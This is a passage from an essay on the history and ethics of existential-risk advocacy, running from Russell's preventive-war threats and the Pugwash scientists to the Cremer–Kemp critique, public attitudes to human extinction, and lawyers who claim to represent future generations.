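Ten years earlier Russell had wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into accepting a world government. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Ray Perkins, 1994) collects more than a dozen of Russell's public statements on the subject. In October 1945 Russell wrote that war would be justifiable if the Soviet Union had time to reflect and still refused to join a world confederation, and that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". In December 1947 he told an audience in London that the West should offer Russia an alliance and say, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He added that he expected Russia to give way.

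Perkins emphasizes that expectation, because someone who thinks a threat will work isn't planning a war. By 1948 Russell was less hopeful. In a private letter that May to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, he was harsher than in his public statements, writing that "Communism must be wiped out" and adding, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

Russell's later explanations kept changing. In 1951 he acknowledged having once hoped that threats would work. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that the story was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He claimed that he had completely forgotten his old view when he denied it. Perkins doesn't believe this, because the 1953 denial referred readers to the 1951 admission. He suspects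 that Russell admitted to the milder policy of threats to draw attention away from what the letter said.

David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, objects even to the phrase "preventive war". He compares Russell, who wanted peace, to a police officer who threatens a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession. The distinction is fair, and von Neumann, who reportedly asked why America shouldn't bomb the Russians that very day, plainly wanted an attack. But Russell told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", and the people bombed would have taken little comfort from knowing that the threat had been conditional. The distinction also didn't reassure the Cambridge University Labour Club, which Bone records condemning its own president's views on preventive war by 28 votes to 8 in November 1950.

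Some invented figures show how a sincere person could end up here. Suppose the threat has a 70 per cent chance of working, and that if it fails, the war kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is

0.3 × 10 million = 3 million

Suppose that without the threat there is a 20 per cent chance of a later war, fought with hydrogen bombs, that kills 500 million:

0.2 × 500 million = 100 million

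On these figures, the threat looks far better. It would look better even if it were certain to fail, because 10 million is still much less than 100 million. The result depends mainly on the size of the disaster Russell hoped to prevent, and hardly at all on his optimism about the Soviet response, which matters so much to his defenders. If that disaster is the end of humanity, the same arithmetic will justify almost any amount of force, and someone with no wish to rule others can end up supporting the same actions as a conqueror.

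Russell's argument is weakest where it assumes that the war would be small. He thought it "might be so short as not to involve utter ruin", but American planners were less sure. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in the middle of 1948. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a secret military study, considered an attack on seventy Soviet cities with more than a hundred bombs. It estimated that 2.7 million people would die and that the Soviet Union would probably fight on.

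This is the best evidence from this period that someone who wanted to save humanity was prepared to coerce it. It counts against Russell much more than against the movement. Einstein also wanted a world government, but he proposed inviting the Russians and, if they refused, starting without them and letting them join later.

### Twenty-two people in Pugwash

The manifesto called for a conference of scientists. A plan to meet in India collapsed during the Suez and Hungarian crises of 1956, and the organisers turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist who had offered to pay if they met in his home village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They told him they would control the programme and the publicity. Russell had turned down a similar offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, as Rotblat (1998) recalls in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*.

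Russell wrote in a draft of the invitation that the scientists would "represent nobody, but follow only the dictates of their own consciences". This was more modest than a claim to speak for the species, and probably more defensible. Muller didn't think anyone would believe it, and had warned Russell in 1955 that people would have to regard participants from communist countries as delegates.

The organisers sent 64 invitations. Thirty people accepted, and 22 came in July 1957. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* lists the attendees' countries.

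| Country | Participants |
|---|---|
| United States | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 3 |
| Japan | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Canada | 2 |
| Australia, Austria, China, France, Poland | 1 each |

Fourteen of the participants were physicists, and only one, a lawyer, came from outside science and medicine. All were men. Ruth Adams, who later edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attended officially as a secretary, though Rotblat says she took an active part in the discussions.

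Many people in the West assumed that Pugwash was a Soviet front, and the organisers worked hard to avoid looking like one. Eric Burhop, a left-wing British physicist who had done much of the preparation, attended but wasn't on the list of participants, because Russell feared his name would do harm. The suspicion had some basis. At the first session the Soviet interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, added party propaganda to his translation of a colleague's speech, until the Russian-born biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch stood up and translated it correctly.

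Eaton became a problem too. He paid for three of the first five conferences, befriended the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and in 1959 insisted on changes to a conference statement. The American organisers then publicly distanced themselves from him, and the group stopped asking for his money. In 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union.

### Linus Pauling and the Senate

The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, wanted as many supporters as he could get. In 1957 he began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and in January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists from 44 countries who had signed it. Like Franck and colleagues, they argued that scientists had a special duty to speak because they understood the danger.

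In June 1960 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling to Washington. Senators suspected that a communist organisation had helped to collect so many signatures. They already had access to the signatories' names, and demanded the names of the people who had gathered the signatures. Pauling refused, saying that those people would suffer reprisals. He refused again in October, but the subcommittee didn't charge him with contempt of Congress.

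It was reasonable for the senators to ask whether a foreign government was behind a campaign to change American defence policy, but they could not have learned from the answer whether fallout causes cancer. The helpers could also have lost their jobs because of it, in a decade when people were fired for less. Pauling knew of such risks first-hand, since the State Department had refused him a passport in 1952.

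### What the archives added

The evidence for the scientists' sincerity has grown stronger. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme worth fearing, giving up a place in a major physics project. The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes an article that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, and several colleagues drafted for their leaders in 1954. They warned that a nuclear war could end all life on Earth. The article was never published, so they can't have written it to win applause in the West, and they had professional reasons to praise their own weapons.

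Soviet archives also confirm that Moscow tried to manage the scientists. Bone cites a Communist Party file in which officials judged it "inappropriate" for the independent-minded physicist Pyotr Kapitza to attend the planned meeting in India. In 1960 the head of the Soviet group, Alexander Topchiev, invited Pugwash to join a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat blocked the proposal as propaganda, and by his account Topchiev privately thanked him afterwards. Rotblat had an interest in appearing independent, but a British official also complained in a letter that it was difficult to get him "to pay any attention to what we think", so he seems to have ignored both sides.

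In 1994 Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, made a much more serious allegation, that Oppenheimer, Bohr and Leo Szilard, who co-wrote the Franck Report, had knowingly helped Soviet spies. The claim has not held up, and the FBI said it had no credible evidence for it. Spies did work in the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, but they did not run the campaign for international control.

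Applying the symmetry test also reveals some Western money. The British Foreign Office subsidised a series of anti-communist booklets to which Russell contributed. He was also an honorary president of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, whose American branch accused others of communist sympathies. In the 1960s journalists revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the Congress.

The scientists' forecasts were good on technology and poor on politics. Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. According to Rotblat, American leaders had expected it to take decades. But the movement's slogans offered only two choices, world government or a final war, and neither has happened. This shows that the scientists gave too little thought to a third possibility,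 in which hostile states keep their bombs and agree to limits on them. It doesn't prove that the danger was small, since a world that took a serious risk and survived would look the same.

Their main proposal probably never had much chance. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima, and it is hard to believe any American offer in 1946 would have stopped him. The evidence on whether nuclear war could cause extinction is still mixed. The manifesto warned mainly of fallout, whereas recent research gives more weight to smoke that would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would still leave survivors.

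### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The campaigners had their clearest success with a much smaller demand. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Solly Zuckerman, who advised the British government during the negotiations, said nearly thirty years later that pressure from Pugwash had "played a real part in pushing us along". McMaster University calls that role crucial, but this is difficult to prove because public anger about fallout and fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis also pushed governments towards a treaty.

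The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't slow the arms race much, because the three governments kept testing underground and France and China refused to sign. Unlike a manifesto or petition, it had the consent of an elected body, the US Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19. On October 10, the day the treaty came into force, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize, an award that *Life* magazine called "A Weird Insult from Norway".

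## The dispute over who defines existential risk, from 2021

The scientists who signed the 1955 manifesto feared that everyone would die. In 2002, Nick Bostrom gave the study of existential risk its founding definition, which covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and most of the field followed him. In December 2021, two researchers in the field objected that a small group was treating its own hopes for the future as humanity's.

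In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised people they worked with. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought academic attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue", but they objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, the set of ideas behind the best-known books and papers on the subject. They argued that its supporters define existential risk using moral beliefs that few people share, while speaking about humanity as a whole and increasingly advising governments. They added that an unrepresentative belief can still be true, so their argument is mainly about whether these supporters have the standing to define the risk for everyone.

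### How a peaceful world can count as a catastrophe

In 2013 Bostrom refined his definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He listed four ways this could happen. Humanity might die out before reaching "technological maturity", which is roughly the highest level of "economic productivity and control over nature" that is physically feasible. It might never reach maturity because civilisation collapses or stops advancing. It might reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects.

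If desirable development requires technological maturity, then a society that never reaches it has lost its potential, even if its members are content. Cremer and Kemp give the example of people who live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major new technology. Under Bostrom's definition, that future is in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Two outcomes in one category needn't be equally bad, but Bostrom's estimates of the future bring these two very close. Suppose that 10 billion people are always alive on this peaceful Earth and that each lives for 100 years. Over a billion years that makes

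10 billion × (1 billion ÷ 100) = 10¹⁷ lives

Bostrom has suggested that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support 10⁵⁸ happy lives. The peaceful world would contain only this fraction of them:

10¹⁷ ÷ 10⁵⁸ = 10⁻⁴¹

Someone who simply adds up happy lives would therefore regard it as an almost total loss.

That conclusion depends on three beliefs, which Cremer and Kemp treat as the core of the techno-utopian approach. Transhumanists think forms of life beyond present human biology are worth exploring, and without that belief the digital minds would not be counted. Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, so they count every extra happy person as an improvement. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. Someone who rejected the last belief could accept the figure of 10⁵⁸ and still spend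 the money on hospitals.

Toby Ord defines existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential" without saying what that potential is. He wants people to make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of what it is. Extinction is an easy case because it rules out nearly everything. But Ord also warns of "desired dystopias", which people choose because ideology or manipulation has corrupted their judgement. One of his examples is a world that completely renounces further technological progress. People who had voted for that would presumably say they had already reflected on it. Cremer and Kemp ask who would decide whether their choice was corrupt.

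Ord also argues on practical grounds that an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually destroy a civilisation without new technology. Cremer and Kemp see no reason why people couldn't develop defences against those without developing every other technology.

The wide definition also confuses the public. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction.

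### What the public thinks of extinction

Cremer and Kemp offer little evidence that few people share these values. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. But no theory had a majority in that survey, and deontology had about 26 per cent, so by this standard every moral theory is unrepresentative. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men, but it doesn't show how many other people agree with them. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how common these values are, and their conclusion that the combination is "likely a rare view" is a plausible guess.

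Researchers have better evidence on a narrower question, which the philosopher Derek Parfit posed in 1984. He compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Most people would rank them in that order, from best to worst, but Parfit asked whether the gap between the first two is greater than the gap between the last two. Anyone who counts only the deaths will choose the first gap. Parfit chose the second, because a few survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

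Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States a version of this question. In their middle case 80 per cent of people die, which makes recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which gap was greater, and the researchers counted those who chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Some participants saw an altered version of the question. The researchers also tested Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, with a dash where a group did not see that version.

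| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| The victims are zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

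Advocates do seem to differ from the public here. But the 86 per cent is only 24 people out of 28, and the researchers found them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, so the figure may not hold for advocates outside that movement. The percentages also leave out anyone who didn't rank extinction last. Including those people lowers the British figure for the plain version to 19 per cent.

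Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and forget the future, and that more of them might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected. The reminder doubled the British figure, but it also gave participants a hint of what the researchers had in mind, and half of them still disagreed after reading it. The 77 per cent is less helpful to longtermists than it looks, because the researchers told participants that the future would have no war, crime or depression, and left digital minds and space colonies out of the description. They also did not ask whether peaceful stagnation would be a catastrophe, the part of Bostrom's definition that Cremer and Kemp find hardest to accept.

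Advocates and the public mostly agree that extinction would be bad. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78 per cent called it bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat lower figures of 69 and 66 per cent in two American samples and 70 per cent in a Chinese one. Most of the others were neutral, and between 6 and 9 per cent thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, so longtermists aren't the only people who care about the future. Coleman and colleagues didn't repeat Parfit's question, and Lucius Caviola worked on both papers, so the gap between advocates and the public on that question still needs an independent replication.

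The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how researchers ask. When Coleman and colleagues asked one American sample about extinction alone, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent but thought it would have to be 30 per cent to be the top priority. In a further experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, as longtermists often do in their arguments. Afterwards they gave extinction no higher a priority than participants who had not had the lesson.

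The charge that advocates are unrepresentative is partly right. Those who put extinction above every other problem, or who argue from the size of the far future, can't say that most people agree with them. Those who say only that extinction would be terrible and that governments should do more to prevent it probably can, at least in the United States. There is no evidence for most of the world, since apart from the advocates, the two teams surveyed only British, American and Chinese people.

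### Experts, citizens and the right to decide

Defenders can also reply that a field of study doesn't have to mirror public opinion. Seismologists, for example, don't locate faults by polling residents. On moral questions, small minorities have sometimes been right. The Quaker Benjamin Lay published a book against slave-keeping in 1737, when many of his fellow Quakers in Pennsylvania still owned slaves, and it would have been wrong of him to wait for a majority. Most unpopular ideas are mistaken, so this does little to vindicate longtermists, but it does mean that the unpopularity of their views doesn't prove them wrong.

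Cremer and Kemp anticipated this reply and answer that the scholars already influence policy. By 2021 the UN Secretary-General had used the idea of existential risk in a major report, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had cited Ord, and a think tank was passing the scholars' advice to the British government. Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on risks from AI. A seismologist would need a mandate to order people out of their homes, even though she needs none to locate a fault.

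A stronger defence is that preventing extinction serves almost everyone's values. Suppose that a programme cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and count only the 8 billion or so people alive today. The expected number of lives saved is

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

People can want to prevent human extinction without believing in digital minds. Cremer and Kemp largely agree, and they cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, regardless of how many future people it prevented from existing.

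The disagreement is over what to do about the danger. People who think it would be a catastrophe never to build advanced AI will accept more risk in building it than people who could happily live without it. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord considered AI the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommended research into making it safe, not stopping or delaying it. In a footnote they observe that people in the field are often more willing to restrict dangerous biological research than AI research, and suggest that the difference may be "about desire, not tractability". Here they move from questioning the field's standing to questioning its motives, and later events count against their suggestion. Since 2023 many well-known advocates have called for a pause or a ban on the most advanced AI, though others have continued to build it.

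Cremer and Kemp's remedies are meant to keep moral assumptions from entering the science unnoticed. Scientists would study how global catastrophes happen and how they might lead to extinction, separately from whether extinction is bad and what sort of society people should want. Researchers would state their moral assumptions openly and recruit colleagues with different backgrounds and beliefs. They would also borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, where experts examine how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as the hazard itself. Policy recommendations would go to deliberative assemblies and need the approval of ordinary citizens.

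Cremer and Kemp see the assemblies partly as a safeguard against governments using the threat of extinction to claim emergency powers. They fear that scholars will supply the justification, as they think Bostrom did when he discussed worldwide surveillance, and they expect ordinary citizens to refuse such measures. They also expect assemblies to make better decisions, relying on models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals. This support is shaky, since the models describe idealised problem-solvers and the mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the mathematics doesn't support the conclusion.

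An assembly would also be unrepresentative in one respect, because future people couldn't attend it. A longtermist might say that this leaves out nearly everyone. There is no sign that most voters want citizens' assemblies to vet advice about extinction, so Cremer and Kemp's proposal is probably a minority view too, though by their own reasoning that doesn't make it wrong.

Cremer and Kemp republished the paper as a book chapter in 2024 with few changes. Their account of "existential ethics" now deals more explicitly with how to organise present societies. They also make a sharper accusation in a new summary, calling the techno-utopian approach undemocratic because of its "alignment with the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk" (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). This is only half convincing, because optimism about technology certainly suits people who invest in AI, but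 warnings that lead to calls for a ban do not.

### Twenty-eight drafts

Cremer described the making of the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She and Kemp had more than twenty people review it, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and released the twenty-eighth version. She wrote that they had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she added.

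Funders soon replied beneath the post. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said the story pained him and offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism of longtermism. One grantmaker promised that such criticism wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions. Another commenter said that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These promises have some value, because anyone who later lost a grant could quote them. But people can censor themselves for fear of a punishment nobody intends, and a researcher who never learns why her application failed can't tell whether the fear was justified.

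The evidence for the pressure is mainly Cremer's own account. She named nobody, and a commenter reasonably asked what "tried to prevent" meant and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Other people tell similar stories. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a 2023 forum post, describes critics who pretend to be deferential or stupid and disguise their objections as questions, because colleagues might otherwise call them "non-value-aligned". If motives are judged by what people are willing to lose, Cremer and Kemp do well, since they believed they were risking their careers in a small field.

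The same commenter thought the paper asserted more than it argued and left out obvious replies, including the difficulty of representing future generations. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had wanted to list open questions, and that the field's standard texts had never had to meet such a high standard. They had also remarked that it is unclear why a future without industry would be abhorrent. A reader objected that nearly half of all children would die in it, which is a good answer that doesn't depend on utilitarianism.

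Readers also disagreed about when a funder may turn a critic down. Refusing to pay for bad research is part of a funder's job, but few people are good at judging attacks on their own beliefs. Cremer wanted more funders, so that no single one could decide a critic's future. One commenter thought this would help but pointed out that each funder would still face the same difficulty.

### Eugenics and the argument from ancestry

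Cremer and Kemp say they agree with parts of longtermism. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, is much harsher. In 2021 the magazine Aeon ran an essay by Torres under a headline that called longtermism "the world's most dangerous secular credo". In *Selling longtermism* (Salon, 2022), Torres accused longtermists of spreading their influence behind the scenes for years and then starting a "media blitz" to win over the public. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary also describes the publicity for MacAskill's 2022 book, including an endorsement from Elon Musk. Her main objection is that longtermism draws attention away from the political and economic causes of present suffering.

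The publicity is poor evidence of bad motives. Most authors would accept a magazine profile if offered one, and a movement with something to hide would have reason not to explain its aims in a best-seller.

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-led an AI ethics team at Google, published a broader argument. They use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many members of these movements hope that technology will let people live far longer, become far more intelligent and settle in space. Gebru and Torres trace these hopes to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and argue that the race to build human-level AI continues that movement's project. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books also links the fear of human extinction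 to eugenics.

Some of this history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks briefly discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that intellectually talented people would have too few children, though he thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant long before it mattered. In 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. Critics complained that he hadn't clearly withdrawn the claim.

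But eugenics was so popular among reformers and scientists a century ago that many harmless projects have roots in it. Early campaigners for birth control and nature conservation supported it, and Francis Galton, who coined the word, also introduced the idea of correlation to statistics. Statisticians still use correlation, and nobody takes this as a sign that they support eugenics. A movement's descent from eugenics is therefore very weak evidence of what its members want now.

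The link to eugenics can still help a critic decide what to examine. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed worth, and many wanted the state to decide who could have children. Bostrom's email is a better reason for suspicion than Huxley's presidency, because Bostrom founded much of the present field, but it is evidence about only one man. Most transhumanists want individuals, rather than the state, to choose enhancements. Cremer and Kemp worry that this could produce an enhanced elite that rules over the rest. Their objection is to a present aim, so its strength doesn't depend on Huxley.

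The acronym TESCREAL also covers people who want opposite policies. Some want to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that both sides want the same utopian future and disagree only about how to reach it. That answer fits Yudkowsky, a longtime transhumanist, but it hardly fits an effective altruist who donates money for mosquito nets.

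The atomic scientists are a useful test of the link between eugenics and the fear of extinction. Russell had written in favour of sterilising people he considered mentally defective. Hermann Muller, who signed the 1955 manifesto, spent years promoting the idea that couples should have children with sperm from outstanding men. Muller had also won a Nobel prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, so he was well worth listening to on fallout. People who rightly rejected his ideas about breeding still needed to know whether the fallout would harm them.

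## Lawyers who act for future generations

Lawyers normally speak for a client who hires them, tells them what she wants and can dismiss them. Some lawyers who work on existential risk say they act for future generations, who can't do any of those things. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, asked them how they could be accountable to such a client. His study, *Existential Advocacy*, appeared in the Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics in 2024.

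### Three years among the advocates

Bliss calls these people "existential advocates", a name they don't use themselves. He focused on the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020 and which later became the Institute for Law & AI. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed 59 of its online meetings and read internal documents. He also interviewed 53 people who worked full-time across eighteen organisations.

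He began each interview by asking how the person had become interested in existential risk. Then he asked how they saw the danger, how their organisation handled disagreement and emotion, and what they thought the law could do. He also asked the lawyers how their profession fitted with belonging to a movement. Their ideas ranged from suing a laboratory with poor safety practices to persuading courts to recognise rights for people not yet born. The project first worked on engineered pandemics, then moved towards AI once its members saw more chances to influence the law there.

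Bliss came to agree that existential risk matters, contributed to the project's strategy discussions and invited participants to comment on a draft. He admits that his good relations with them probably colour some of his interpretations. He also reports that "some" or "most" participants held a view, without giving numbers, so his study is better evidence of which views these advocates hold than of how common each view is.

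Bliss's notes from internal meetings come close to a private record. He repeatedly heard people argue about whether existential risk mattered as much as they supposed, and one participant told him that anyone who proved AI safety wasn't a big problem "would be celebrated". This counts against the charge of deceit, though less than leaked emails would, because everyone knew he was taking notes. Bliss thought they welcomed dissent far more than academics do, whereas Cremer described senior scholars trying to stop her from publishing. Both accounts could be accurate, since disagreeing with friendly colleagues in a meeting is much less risky than doing so where funders can read it.

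Participants also told him that they often play down their uncertainty when they talk to policymakers, who dislike the movement's habit of qualifying everything. Lawyers routinely play down doubts for their clients, but in court an opposing lawyer can usually point them out. An official at a private briefing may hear only one side and think the advocates are surer than they are.

Critics found a simpler reason for suspicion in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. He had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk and went to prison for fraud. Some journalists and academics then dismissed the cause as a billionaire's fantasy or as public relations. But his motives are poor evidence about the motives of people who took jobs in a field he helped fund. According to Bliss, the movement had until recently advised law students to take highly paid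 jobs and donate money, so the people Bliss met had probably passed up better salaries.

### Whom they serve

The members of the Legal Priorities Project disagreed about whether they represented anyone. Some said that a lawyer can't have a client she can't hear from. At one meeting Bliss suggested that they might be accountable to the "astronomical value" of future lives, of which there could be 10¹⁶ or more. The group disliked the phrase, mainly because most of them doubted that the far future should come before everything else. Someone proposed "internal accountability" instead. Because future people can't give feedback, the lawyers would have to answer to their own moral reasoning and their methods for doing the most good.

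That answer is honest but worrying, because it makes the lawyers judges of their own work. The people Bliss studied try to compensate by offering prizes for criticism and asking for counterarguments in meetings. Those practices may catch mistakes in reasoning but are less likely to catch an assumption that the whole group shares.

Participants suggested that future people would want their basic needs met, starting with survival, and few of them would probably disagree. Participants also suggested that future people would want to keep their options open, so people today should avoid doing anything irreversible. The second suggestion doesn't settle much about AI, because a permanent ban would take away an option, and building a machine that nobody can control would take away nearly all of them. Someone still has to judge how likely each outcome is and how much the lost options would have been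 worth.

They also disagreed about how much they owed to people alive now. One said it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of present humans, who tend to ignore unlikely disasters and distant descendants. Another considered democracy less inclusive than the movement because democracy counts only the living. But most also felt answerable to the living, since a catastrophe would kill them too and would probably hurt the poor most.

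Some participants used the living to keep themselves honest. They reminded one another that the $5,000 they might spend on an event could instead save a child from a preventable disease. The comparison depends heavily on who counts. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the event saves one expected life by cutting the chance of extinction by

1 ÷ 8 billion

With 10¹⁶ future people, the necessary cut is more than a million times smaller:

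1 ÷ 10¹⁶

Nobody could detect either change, so a lawyer who relies on the second figure can justify almost any event she wants to hold. The child at least gives her a reason to ask whether the event will achieve anything.

Several participants were uneasy about who was missing from their discussions. In a 2020 survey, the wider effective altruism movement was about 70 per cent male and 76 per cent white, with a median age of 27. Diplomats from poorer countries were often reluctant to support proposals on existential risk, partly because their people had more urgent problems and partly because they distrusted the countries the idea came from. Bliss suggests that privileged people may feel present suffering less keenly and so find it easier to worry about the future.

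A Kenyan member of the project reported a more encouraging result. He taught an eleven-week course to about sixty law students in Nairobi, some of whom at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" given the poverty and corruption around them. By the end, the students he surveyed rated people in the far future as the most deserving of concern. This shows that the idea can appeal to people outside Oxford and California. But students often give a teacher the answer he hopes for, and sixty volunteers on a course don't represent Kenyans in general.

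### Claims, audiences and power

People can represent others without being elected. In *The Representative Claim*, Michael Saward (2006) argues that all representation consists of claims, which audiences accept or reject, and that winning an election is only one way to support such a claim. Anyone who claims to represent a group has to describe it, and the description is always selective. In the British election of 2005, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard described voters as deeply worried about immigration. Many of them didn't accept that description, and he lost.

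The advocates' claim has the same structure. They describe future people as wanting to survive and to keep their options open, and present themselves as suited to protect those interests. Judges and officials then decide whether to believe them. Saward stresses that people can always challenge a claim about themselves by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Howard's voters did so at the ballot box. But all judges could accept the advocates' claim before any of the people it describes had heard it. Saward sets aside which claims are legitimate, so his theory explains how the lawyers might come to count as representatives but not whether they should.

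In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), Linda Alcoff is more concerned with the harm such speakers can do. She was writing about feminists and academics who speak for people with less power than themselves. In a passage that Saward quotes, she says that people who speak for others help to construct who those others are, rather than simply discovering and reporting it. The advocates are open to this criticism because the future people they describe have much the same priorities as they do. As several participants acknowledged, values have changed enormously over the centuries. People in 2500 may care about things that would baffle a lawyer today.

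Alcoff recommends that speakers examine their urge to speak and often resist it, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain open to criticism, and look at the effects of their words. She doesn't conclude that everyone should keep quiet, since silence can be a way of avoiding responsibility. Often the best result is that speakers make room for people who can speak for themselves. Although the unborn can't speak, the advocates can make room for the diplomats who think that hunger should come first.

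Lawyers may become representatives even if they deny that they represent anyone. In *Speaking for Others*, Wendy Salkin (2024) calls someone an informal representative if an audience treats them as speaking for others although nobody has elected or formally selected them. A woman who goes to a council meeting to complain about her own street may become her neighbours' representative because the councillors treat her as one. Similarly, a minister who asks the Legal Priorities Project what future generations need gives its lawyers the role of representative, whether they want it or not.

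Salkin thinks the role is valuable, especially for people whom elections leave out, such as undocumented immigrants. But representatives also have duties to treat the group democratically, for instance by consulting its members and listening to their complaints, and to promote justice for it in the wider society. The lawyers can try to promote justice for future generations, but they can't consult them. One of Salkin's main examples is the Black educator Booker T. Washington, who in 1895 promised white southerners, on behalf of Black Americans, that his people would be patient and wouldn't agitate for social equality. W. E. B. Du Bois attacked that bargain in print. The people of 2200 can't respond to advocates who strike a bad bargain for them now.

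In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Jennifer Rubenstein thinks critics of international charities should ask whether the charities misuse their power, which in some cases resembles a government's, rather than whether they represent people badly. The Economist raised the question of representation in 2000 when it asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" But most international charities deny that they represent the poor, and in one survey fewer than 10 per cent claimed to speak for poorer countries or for organisations there. Critics who accuse them of representing people badly therefore get stuck arguing about whether they represent people at all.

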